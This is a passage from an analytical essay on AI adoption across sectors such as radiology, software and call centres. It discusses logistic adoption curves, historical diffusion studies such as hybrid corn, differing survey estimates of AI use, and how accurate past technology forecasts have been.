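This combines a forecast about capability, due in 2021, with an assumption about jobs. The forecast was at least in the right direction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says that Google's medical AI performs on par with doctors in some diagnostic work, including reading scans. The assumption about jobs has held up poorly. Narayanan uses radiology as a case study because projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan adds that this growth does not seem to be due to any identified capability where radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

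Demand is another explanation. The number of radiologists a hospital needs depends on how many scans it does and how long a radiologist spends on each one. If AI cuts the time per scan by 30 percent but the number of scans rises by 43 percent, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before, and it needs more if scans rise further. An ageing population and cheaper scans could produce such growth.

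This explanation fails if regulators and insurers let AI read most scans with no radiologist involved, because radiologists' time per scan then falls to nearly zero and no plausible growth in scanning makes up for it. Rising employment while AI assists radiologists is therefore poor evidence about employment if AI can replace them. Radiology could be on its own path, with doctors permanently responsible for reading scans, or it could be following the same path as other sectors, but later. Hinton's error was to predict employment directly from AI's capability, and it would be a similar error to conclude from his failed prediction that the job is safe.

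### Software, where little stands in the way

Programmers don't need a licence to use AI. They can test code before releasing it and usually undo a mistake afterwards, and most are comfortable with new tools. The multi-path view predicts fast adoption in programming, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI support that prediction.

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders could not check how much the agents had copied from public examples. The paper still counts the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks. The prompt's length suggests that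 people remain useful for deciding in detail what to build.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also finds the human role strongest in working out unclear requirements, designing secure systems and following clients' changing needs. Some of that is tacit judgment, which better AI may acquire. Deciding what a client wants is different, because the client may not know until they see a version they dislike.

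Progress in software is a problem for the rest of the argument because it makes it more likely that AI could adapt itself to the job, as *Lab vs. Life* suggests. Much of the cost of reorganising a hospital or a bank comes from software work, such as connecting old databases, moving records and rewriting forms. An agent that does this work cheaply removes an obstacle to adoption in every sector at once.

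Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that general AI methods had not removed the need to build applications by hand. They cited social media recommendation systems, which can need roughly a million lines of ordinary code around the AI model. This argument is much weaker now that AI agents write code of this kind.

A stronger reply is that integration also requires people to agree. Someone has to decide who may see a patient's records, which department gives up staff, and who takes the blame when the new arrangement fails. An agent can draft the options, but the people concerned still have to accept one. Palantir, which sells data software, still places its own employees at clients' sites. So cheap integration should shorten the lag where the obstacle is mainly technical, but it does not reduce the frictions most likely to be permanent.

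### Call centres

Call centres ought to adopt AI soon after the software industry. Most calls need no licensed professional, and a wrong answer about a parcel does little harm. According to the essay *Where will call center workers go*, a person costs $2 to $10 per call and an AI agent will cost pennies. It says adoption started slowly because the technology was not ready. A few well-known companies laid off their call centre staff and rehired them shortly afterwards, and customers strongly prefer to deal with people.

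Call center employment has now begun to decline. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

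The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the decline, but other office work makes a useful comparison. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in line with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, call centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slump would have hit both. The loss is still small, at about 2 percent a year since the peak. At that rate, it would take more than thirty years to halve the workforce, but the decline is getting steeper, which suggests that the rate won't hold.

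The Philippines seems to contradict this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that, according to the country's industry association, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7 percent increase that brought the total to 1.68 million.

The figures may conflict partly because the Philippine total includes business process work other than answering calls and covers 2025, while Revelio's figures run into 2026. But jobs may also be moving between countries. Fortune cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. It also quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that something similar is happening to labour, since countries can trade it more easily when language is less of a barrier. If she is right, AI is helping Filipino workers take over calls from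 richer countries, while chatbots take other calls from workers in both places.

Employment growth can also hide substantial automation. A 2025 study found that AI assistance let customer support staff resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. If all Philippine contact centres had made that gain in one year while increasing their staff by 3.7 percent, they would have handled 19 percent more work. Without the productivity gain, that work would have required roughly 250,000 additional jobs. The real gain was probably smaller, because not every firm uses AI this way, but the calculation shows why The Straits Times warns that employment totals do not isolate AI's effect.

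The association has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. The old target required growth of about 9.6 percent a year and the new one about 4 percent, so the cut looks partly like a correction of an ambitious plan. A separate threat is an American bill to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. If it makes Filipino workers more expensive for American clients, some of those clients could turn to AI instead.

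The Philippine industry could end up handling complicated cases, doing healthcare administration and supervising automated systems, while AI takes the routine calls. The industry would then not be fully automated, but the people who now work in it would not necessarily get the remaining jobs. Revelio Labs finds that only 10.8 percent of the call centre workers who change jobs in the middle-income countries it studied move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

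## Telling a late sector from one on a different path

In June 2026, 58 percent of British businesses in information and communication used AI, compared with 13 percent in construction, according to the UK's statistics office, the ONS. Construction firms may be late and eventually catch up, or they may be on a different path and level off far below information and communication firms. The June figures fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires data on how adoption changes over time.

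### The adoption curve

Economists often write the S-shaped adoption curve as a logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

P(t) is the share of firms in a sector that have adopted the technology by year t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint, t₀, is the year in which adoption reaches half of K. The speed, b, determines how steep the curve is. With b = 1, adoption takes about four years to climb from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling, and with b = 0.5 it takes about eight.

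Sectors on one path share K. If they also share b, the difference between their midpoints is the lag in years. Sectors on different paths have different values of K. (This covers only how many firms adopt. Two sectors could both reach 90 percent and still use AI for very different work.)

Suppose adoption is at 20 percent today in three sectors. Adoption grows at the same speed in the first two, but they have different ceilings. The third has a high ceiling, and adoption there grows slowly.

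| | Two years ago | Last year | Today | In 5 years | In 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **K = 90%, b = 0.5** | 8.6% | 13.3% | 20% | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| **K = 25%, b = 0.5** | 14.9% | 17.7% | 20% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| **K = 90%, b = 0.13** | 16.2% | 18.1% | 20% | 31.8% | 71.4% |

Today's level of adoption doesn't show which sector is which, but the growth rate can help. Adoption on this curve grows each year by a fraction b(1 − P/K) of its current level, so the first sector is growing by about 7.8 percentage points a year and the second by 2. Anyone who knew that both had a speed of 0.5 could use these rates to tell them apart immediately.

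Nobody knows the speed in advance, though, and the third sector is also growing by 2 points a year. It differs from the second in whether its yearly gains are rising or shrinking. Yearly gains rise until adoption reaches half its ceiling and shrink after that. In the past two years, the second sector gained 2.8 and then 2.3 points, while the third gained 1.8 and then 1.9. A survey that is off by a point or two would miss this difference.

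The ceiling is even harder to estimate at the start. Suppose two sectors both begin at 2 percent with b = 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 90 percent and the other a ceiling of 45 percent. After four years they are at 13 and 12 percent, and after eight they are at 50 and 32 percent. Far below the ceiling, the curve is nearly exponential for any K, so early data contain very little information about K.

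### Hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted separate logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed among corn farmers in American states and smaller districts. This reduced the differences between areas to three numbers: a starting date, a speed and a ceiling.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) counts an area as having started once farmers planted 10 percent of its corn land with hybrids. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Southern farmers had good reason to start late, because breeders had to develop new hybrids for each locality and few good ones for the South existed before the mid-1940s. In 1959 the hybrid share of corn land in the South was still rising, and Griliches expected it to level off at 70 to 80 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt.

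The South was mainly late in adopting hybrid seed, but the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas were on a different path. Adoption there had already levelled off at about 30 to 60 percent. Yields were low and variable, so hybrid seed was profitable only on the better land or under irrigation.

Differences in profit explained much of the pattern. Hybrids raised yields by roughly 15 to 20 percent everywhere, which meant an extra 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that yields 50 but only 3 or 4 on an acre that yields 20. Areas with higher yields and more corn per farm adopted hybrids faster and generally reached higher adoption ceilings.

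Griliches could measure the ceilings because farmers had been planting hybrids commercially for about 25 years and adoption had leveled off in most areas. He warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn would change even these ceilings, so a low ceiling could simply mean that breeders had not yet produced a seed worth planting on poor land.

### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) applied a similar idea to 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They assumed that a technology's diffusion curve has the same basic shape in every country but can shift sideways or up and down. The sideways shift is the adoption lag, the time the technology takes to arrive. The vertical shift is the intensity of use, or how much the country uses the technology relative to the size of its economy.

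Lags averaged 42 years but shrank over time, and they shrank most in the countries that had been slowest. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use a technology is wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western countries did.

This difference was large enough to matter for incomes. Western incomes were 1.9 times non-Western ones in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, a 3.9-fold increase in the ratio. In Comin and Mestieri's model, changes in adoption lags and intensity alone produce a 2.9-fold increase. Lags matter most in the model's nineteenth century and intensity in its twentieth.

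The study shows that countries can become more alike in who has a technology while growing further apart in how much they use it. Most surveys of AI adoption could miss such a gap because they count who has the technology. The study does not explain why intensity of use diverged, and its findings about countries may not apply to sectors of one economy.

### One country, six adoption rates

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. The figures below illustrate this for the United States in late 2025. They come mainly from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

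| What the figure counts | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Firms that used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks | 10% |
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Share of the workforce at firms whose executives report using language models | 54% |
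| Share of the workforce at firms whose executives report using any AI | 78% |

The first two rows differ because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports measured adoption of about 10 percent before the change and 18 percent after. A restaurant that used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could now count as an adopter.

Weighting explains the next jump. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but provide 27 percent of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent of firms and provide 56 percent of jobs. Large firms also use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates recent average use rates of 41 percent for the largest firms and 21 to 24 percent for the size groups with fewer than 50 employees.

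Allen thinks sampling and the unit of counting are the most important reason for the differences. But the 32 and 78 percent figures both weight firms by employment, so something else must explain much of that gap. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think only of substantial uses, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. About a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI.

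British figures vary just as much. The ONS puts adoption at 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees, and cites 71 percent from the survey of executives. Technopolis Group reports 16 percent of all businesses, based on a government survey it helped carry out in early 2025. *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) gives 41 percent, but only of businesses that handle digitised data. The ONS also reports that 55 percent of employees say they use AI for work or education. That is higher than its 35 percent for businesses, perhaps because many employees use AI that their employer hasn't formally adopted.

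*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, in which the share of enterprises using AI rose from 8 to 20 percent between 2023 and 2025, with Denmark highest at 42 percent. In the Danish survey that the paper analyses, about half of firms were already using generative AI in 2024.

A high adoption rate can also hide very light use. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years, and nearly as many reported none on productivity. The executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise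 only to 75 percent within three years. If they are right, most firms in most sectors will soon use some AI, and knowing that they do won't help much in judging whether the sectors are on the same path.

So it is safest to compare sectors within a single survey that keeps the same wording. A British construction figure from one survey and an American software figure from another could differ by a factor of three for reasons unrelated to construction.

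### Are the gaps closing?

A widening gap between two sectors doesn't prove that they are on different paths. Suppose both have a ceiling of 90 percent and a speed of 0.5, and one is four years behind. When the leader is at 11 percent, the follower is at 2, a gap of 9 points. The gap grows to 34 points when the leader reaches 45 percent, peaks at 42 points two years later, and falls to 20 points four years after the peak. The ratio of the leader's adoption to the follower's falls the whole time, from more than 6 to 1.3, so the follower is catching up by that measure even while the gap in points is growing.

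Allen reports that the share of American manufacturing workers who use generative AI for their job rose by 58 percent, or 14.5 percentage points, in the year to November 2025. That implies a rise from about 25 to 40 percent. In finance the share grew by around 30 percent to reach 63 percent, also a gain of between 14 and 15 points. The gap between the two sectors hardly changed in points, but the ratio of finance's share to manufacturing's fell from about 1.9 to 1.6.

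The change in the Census question also changed the gaps between sectors. It raised measured adoption by 10.6 points in professional services and by 7.5 points in manufacturing. By Allen's percentages, adoption rose from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing. In a few weeks the gap between them grew by 3 points while the ratio fell from nearly 5 to less than 3, mostly because of the new wording. Joining the old figures to the new ones would therefore show convergence or divergence that never happened.

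Since then, the evidence for convergence has been slight. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 percent of information businesses and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May 2026. Neither rate was significantly different from December's. Retail was at about 14 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey, finds that health care and social assistance started 2.9 points above the national rate and was 1.8 points above it by the autumn.

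Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, measured how deeply companies use AI, which most surveys don't. They extracted the passages about AI from the annual reports that large American companies file with the securities regulator, and had a language model score each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). A score of 3 means AI is part of a specific product or process, and a 4 means the company uses it in production and expects savings or revenue from it. The table uses their yearly figures to compare a loose standard of adoption with a strict one.

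| | Score of 3 or more, 2022 | Score of 3 or more, 2025 | Score of 4 or more, 2022 | Score of 4 or more, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Technology** | 54% | 89% | 15% | 62% |
| **Finance** | 33% | 91% | 0% | 23% |
| **All other firms** | 23% | 64% | 3% | 17% |

Finance has caught up completely with technology by the loose standard, but by the strict standard it has fallen further behind, with the gap growing from 15 points to 39. This resembles what Comin and Mestieri found for countries, though it took only three years rather than the longer period they studied.

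The gap could still be a lag. The other firms' 17 percent in 2025 is close to technology firms' 15 percent in 2022. If they are three years behind on the same curve, they should reach 36 percent in 2026 and 62 percent in 2028. That looks unlikely, since their last two yearly gains were about 5 and 6 points. But technology firms jumped from 15 to 36 percent in the first year after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that a single event caused the rise. A similar event could do the same for other firms.

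The scores also mix using AI with selling it. Nvidia has scored 5 every year since 2016, and it sells the chips that AI runs on. Some of the technology sector's lead is therefore a lead in having AI products, and there is no reason to expect a food company to follow. (A company that uses AI heavily but doesn't consider it worth telling investors about would score low, which probably affects utilities more than software firms.)

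### Does the ranking hold?

The ranking of sectors by AI adoption has mostly held over time. Malik (2025), in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, averaged the Census figures from September 2023 to April 2025. Information ranked first at 15.6 percent, followed by professional services at 11.0 percent. The lowest were construction (1.4), accommodation and food (1.6) and wholesale trade (2.3). In the winter of 2025–26, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the national leaders were information, professional services, education and finance, and construction was still near the bottom. Distribution Strategy's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) finds that wholesalers were still behind in May. In Britain, too, information is near the top and construction is far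 below it.

Finance has moved the most. Its rate averaged 5.9 percent in Malik's period, behind real estate at 7.6 percent. According to Allen, finance's rate then more than doubled in the year to September 2025, while the median growth among five large industries was 76 percent.

A stable ranking is weak evidence, however, because sectors keep their order throughout adoption if they have the same ceiling and speed but different starting dates, or the same midpoint and speed but different ceilings. Finance is more informative because it overtook another sector, which means the lags were not fixed, but this doesn't reveal its ceiling.

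### The same technology for different work

Sectors that use AI for different things are on different paths, even if their adoption rates are equal. The change in the Census question provides some evidence on this. Under the old wording, only AI that helped produce a firm's goods or services counted. If few firms adopted AI in the weeks between the two versions, about two thirds of the professional services firms that now count as users were already using AI to produce what they sell, compared with less than two fifths in manufacturing. A consultancy sells documents and analysis, which a language model can help produce, whereas a factory is more likely to use the same model in its office.

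Firms most often use AI for work that nearly every business does. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 52 percent of American firms that use AI use it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. Fifty-seven percent of these firms use it in three or fewer business functions. A hospital that drafts newsletters with AI and one that reads scans with it would look identical in a count of adopters. Office work could therefore become more similar across sectors as every firm adopts the same writing tools, while the core work of nursing or bricklaying stays different.

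Firms also acquire AI in different ways. The ONS finds that manufacturers, shops, hotels and restaurants most often use free software, while information, professional and construction firms are more likely to buy it. Few construction firms use AI, but those that do tend to pay for it.

In Denmark, Pulito and colleagues found that firms with many science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt machine learning and similar technologies, while firms with many graduates in other fields were more likely to adopt generative AI. A single adoption rate combines these technologies, though each could have its own curve and ceiling.

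Yotzov and colleagues report that expectations also differ by sector. Executives in information, communications and administrative support expect larger productivity gains than others do, while those in hotels, food services, wholesale and retail expect larger job cuts. Most of these executives' firms have seen no effect from AI yet, so their predictions are better evidence of how managers plan to use AI than of what will happen.

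Actual effects on employment remain rare in almost every sector. In the Census answers Tabarrok reports for winter 2025–26, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3 percent said it had increased employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. Information was the only sector where fewer than 92 percent reported no change. It also has the highest adoption, so its larger effects could be an early example of what other sectors will experience, or they could be specific to information work.

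AI use has spread among British businesses but barely deepened. The share of businesses using AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to 35 percent in June 2026, while the average number of AI technologies used by each adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. Among adopters with ten or more employees, only 10 percent describe their use as extensive. The ONS calls the number of technologies an imperfect measure, since a firm could run its whole business on one language model.

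### Fitting a ceiling to three years of data

AI adoption among technology firms in the S&P 500 is far enough along to try estimating its ceiling. By the strict standard, adoption was 36 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 62 percent in 2025, so the yearly gains are shrinking. Only one logistic curve passes through those three points, and its ceiling is 75 percent.

But the group contains only 76 firms. If two more of them had scored 4 or 5 in 2025, the ceiling would be 92 percent, and if two fewer had, it would be 65 percent. Scoring errors of that size are plausible. In Yu and colleagues' scores, Fortinet fell from 5 to 3 between 2024 and 2025, and Monolithic Power Systems fell from 4 to 2. Either company may have cut back on AI, or just described it differently in its annual report. A fitted ceiling would mean even less for finance and the other firms, whose gains by this standard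 are still growing or irregular.

Sector figures from the Census are also noisy. Health care's rate went from 21.6 to 18.6 and back up to 21.8 percent in three consecutive surveys in early 2026. Those 3-point swings are several times as large as the half-point change that revealed the low ceiling in the worked example.

A more basic problem is that the curve assumes a fixed ceiling and speed, but AI keeps improving. National adoption averaged 17.9 percent around December 2025, 19.9 percent around late April 2026 and 23.3 percent around the end of August. Each average covers six consecutive Census surveys and is calculated from figures Kent Applied reprints. Adoption grew by 11 percent in the first interval and by 17 percent in the second, which was equally long. On a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling and speed, percentage growth can only slow. Growth also sped up in British Chambers of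 Commerce surveys, in which 23 percent of firms used AI in 2023, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, according to the Institute for Social and Economic Research's *Major jump in tech adoption*.

Better AI may be raising the ceiling on adoption or speeding adoption up, as better hybrids could for corn. The national figure may also combine several adoption curves, with the faster ones gradually dominating. Either way, a ceiling fitted to data from 2023 to 2026 would mostly reflect what AI was useful for in those years.

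No sector has yet levelled off at a low rate for long enough to be comparable to western Kansas, and no late sector has caught up with the technology firms in depth of use. The data therefore can't show whether construction, health care or retail is late or on a different path, or when adoption in any sector will level off. They do show that sectors aren't all following the same curve at the same speed from different starting dates, because finance overtook real estate and its path looks very different under the loose and strict standards.

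Stronger evidence for a separate path would be a sector whose depth of use stays flat for several years while AI improves and other sectors keep adopting it. Detecting this requires surveys that ask the same question repeatedly. The British government has begun revisiting the same topics. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, describes 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April that followed up on the 2025 survey. The US Census Bureau, however, has changed its wording twice in a year. Willison found that since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI".

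## Do technology forecasts in general overestimate speed?

Adding up the medians of several stages makes a forecast too early, and ignoring feedback makes it too late, so we can't tell from arithmetic alone which way forecasters err in practice. The common opinion is that they expect things too soon. *Futurism's Track Record* adds that futurists have been far more accurate about what would become feasible than about when, and have often been too optimistic about the timing. A better-known version comes from Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future. Amara's law is that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

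### What would count as too fast

Amara's law doesn't specify how long the short run or the long run lasts, so almost any outcome fits it. Forecasts that give dates can test it. If the law holds, those dates should be too early for near milestones and too late for distant ones. For example, suppose a forecaster expects adoption to rise by a steady 5 percentage points a year, while actual adoption follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 90 percent, a speed of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 10. The forecaster expects adoption to reach 25 percent in year 5 and 80 percent in year 16, but it reaches 25 percent in year 8 and 80 percent in year 14.

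The simpler claim is that forecast dates are too early, however far ahead the forecast looks. Testing it requires both the year forecast for an event and the year it happened. A pace multiplier expresses the error as the observed speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. For a single event, that is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. If a forecaster expects something in ten years and it takes twenty, the multiplier is 0.5.

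Most studies of old forecasts use a cruder method, counting how many of the predicted events had happened by the predicted year. An event that came twenty years before the deadline counts the same as one that came a week before it, so this method can detect overestimates of speed but not underestimates. Some misses also aren't errors about speed, because the predicted event will never happen.

### Lists with a deadline

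*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped little at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which suggests that diffusion is harder to forecast than capability.

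Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. This fits poorly with the common opinion that people mainly err by expecting too much too soon. If they did, predictions of no change should have been more accurate.

The most famous list of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with below about 50 percent in every other field. Albright attributes this to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967, which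 forecasters could extend.

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed these results for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* and put the overall figure at about 45 percent. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years, and mining with nuclear explosives.

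The judges graded each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"), and Albright counted it as accurate only if its average grade was 2 or lower. This rule was stricter than it looks. If seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. It is fair to count "Not Yet" as a miss for a forecast about the year 2000, but the final score doesn't separate innovations that were merely late from ones like hibernation.

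Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser gauges how literally they meant this from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", meaning probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. Each item on the main list must therefore have seemed more than 83 percent likely to them. Against that standard, 45 percent is very poor. They also expected most of the innovations to arrive "long before" 2000, so they did overestimate speed on this list. It is harder to say whether anyone else would have done better, since nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations.

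Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and Kott and Perconti settled the disagreements. The average score was 0.76. They found that 81 percent of the forecasts scored at least 0.5, and 89 percent pointed to research that was still active and promising. They restated the result in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) as "76% or better", depending on the definition of accuracy. The figure is lower if an accurate forecast is one that scored above 0.5, since only 59 forecasts, or 73 percent, did.

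Kott and Perconti set a fairly low bar for availability. They counted a technology as available if any developed country had qualified a complete system in tests, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it widely. But they made the test harder by removing the forecasters' caveats, which turned "possible if research goes well" into a flat prediction, and by grading in 2018, two years before the deadline. The forecasts also could not all have come true, because one source expected no laser weapons on aircraft while two others expected airborne lasers that could shoot down aircraft.

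Kott and Perconti also cite a small study of mental health care forecasts, whose design is unusually good because it allows a comparison with chance. In 1981, forecasters picked nine developments they expected within thirty years and nine they did not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do that well only about 5 percent of the time.

### Errors in years

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted wait, so an event forecast in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors, such as six years for a forecast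 twenty years ahead.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters predicted events too late as often as too early, which is the best direct evidence against a general bias. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while expert forecasts came true most often. This suggests that experts are better at judging whether something will happen than when.

However, a forecast's timing error can be measured only after the event happens. Suppose the dates of 100 forecasts have all passed and 70 of the events have occurred, 35 earlier than forecast and 35 later. The errors look balanced, but the other 30 events are overdue, so 65 of the 100 forecasts were too fast. If Fye and colleagues' comparison covers only events that occurred, the full set of forecasts leans toward overestimating speed. They also excluded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so their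 result is weak evidence about the long run in Amara's law.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

About every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked experts to predict when future technologies will arrive. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The median answer becomes the forecast. Most topics describe one of four stages: scientists explain something, engineers develop it, it becomes practical, or its use becomes widespread. The surveys therefore contain thousands of forecasts of when technologies will reach a specific stage.

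Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels judged about 70 percent of the topics from the first five surveys at least partly realised. The most recent check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), gives about the same figure for 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. But these topics had at least twenty years to be realised, whatever date the forecasters had given them. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare forecast years with actual years because it is often hard to say exactly when a topic was realised.

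A table in *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), allows a rough comparison. In 1996, NISTEP had panels grade the 1971 and 1977 surveys, and it sorted the topics by forecast date. The figures below combine some of those date groups.

| Forecast date | 1971 survey, at least partly realised | 1971 survey, fully realised | 1977 survey, at least partly realised | 1977 survey, fully realised |
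| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1985 | 77% | 38% | 87% | 40% |
| 1986–1990 | 59% | 20% | 71% | 28% |
| 1991–1995 | 35% | 9% | 54% | 16% |
| 1996–2000 | 26% | 9% | 30% | 7% |
| 2001 or later | 22% | 3% | 18% | 2% |

The most useful row is 1991–1995, because those dates had only just passed. If the experts' dates were as likely to be late as early, about half of the topics forecast for those years should have come true. Counting partial realisation, the 1977 survey meets that standard at 54 percent, but the 1971 survey falls short at 35 percent. If only full realisation counts, the dates in both surveys were much too early.

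The bottom two rows show the opposite error, topics that came true earlier than forecast. In the 1971 survey, about 24 percent of the 84 topics forecast for 1996 or later had already come true at least partly. Of the 560 topics with earlier dates, about 36 percent had not come true even partly. So when partial realisation counts, the experts were often wrong in both directions, though their dates were more often too early. When only full realisation counts, 74 percent of the topics with earlier dates had not come true, and only about 6 percent of those forecast for 1996 or later had already done so.

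These figures don't favour the second half of Amara's law. The 1971 experts were looking 20 to 24 years ahead when they dated topics to 1991–1995, and the 1977 experts only 14 to 18 years. The longer forecasts should have been slower if the law applied, but they were faster. (The two surveys asked about different topics, so this is only a hint.)

The trend across surveys also depends on whether partly realised topics count. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) assesses each of the first five surveys about twenty years later. The fully realised share falls from 28 percent for the first survey to 10 percent for the fifth, but the share that is at least partly realised stays between 63 and 71 percent. (The study's chart shows a higher total for the second survey, but it appears to count the fully realised topics twice.) Topics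 with short-range dates, which are easier to forecast, fell from 24 percent of the first survey to 2 percent of the fifth, so the decline in fully realised topics doesn't necessarily mean that experts became more optimistic.

"Partly realised" can be a very generous grade. Yokoo reports that at the end of 2009, panels gave it to all thirteen topics they considered more than five years ahead of forecast. One was artificial intelligence that mimics how the brain thinks, which experts in the fifth survey had expected in 2017. Another was humanity bringing the earth's heat budget into balance. Yokoo also reports that 29 of the 46 life science topics with dates after 2010 were already at least partly realised, but it is hard to know how many of those a stricter panel would have counted.

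Some technologies really did arrive earlier than forecast. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015, but researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. The 1971 survey was closer, with a date of 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals, which gives a pace multiplier of about 1.1.

Preventing the spread of cancer is the opposite case. For more than three decades, experts expected a practical method in roughly 15 to 20 years. In 1977 they expected it in 1993. Later surveys moved the date to around 2000, then to the early 2000s, and then to 2007 or 2011, depending on which group of experts answered. The ninth survey gave 2023 for the method and 2032 for general clinical use.

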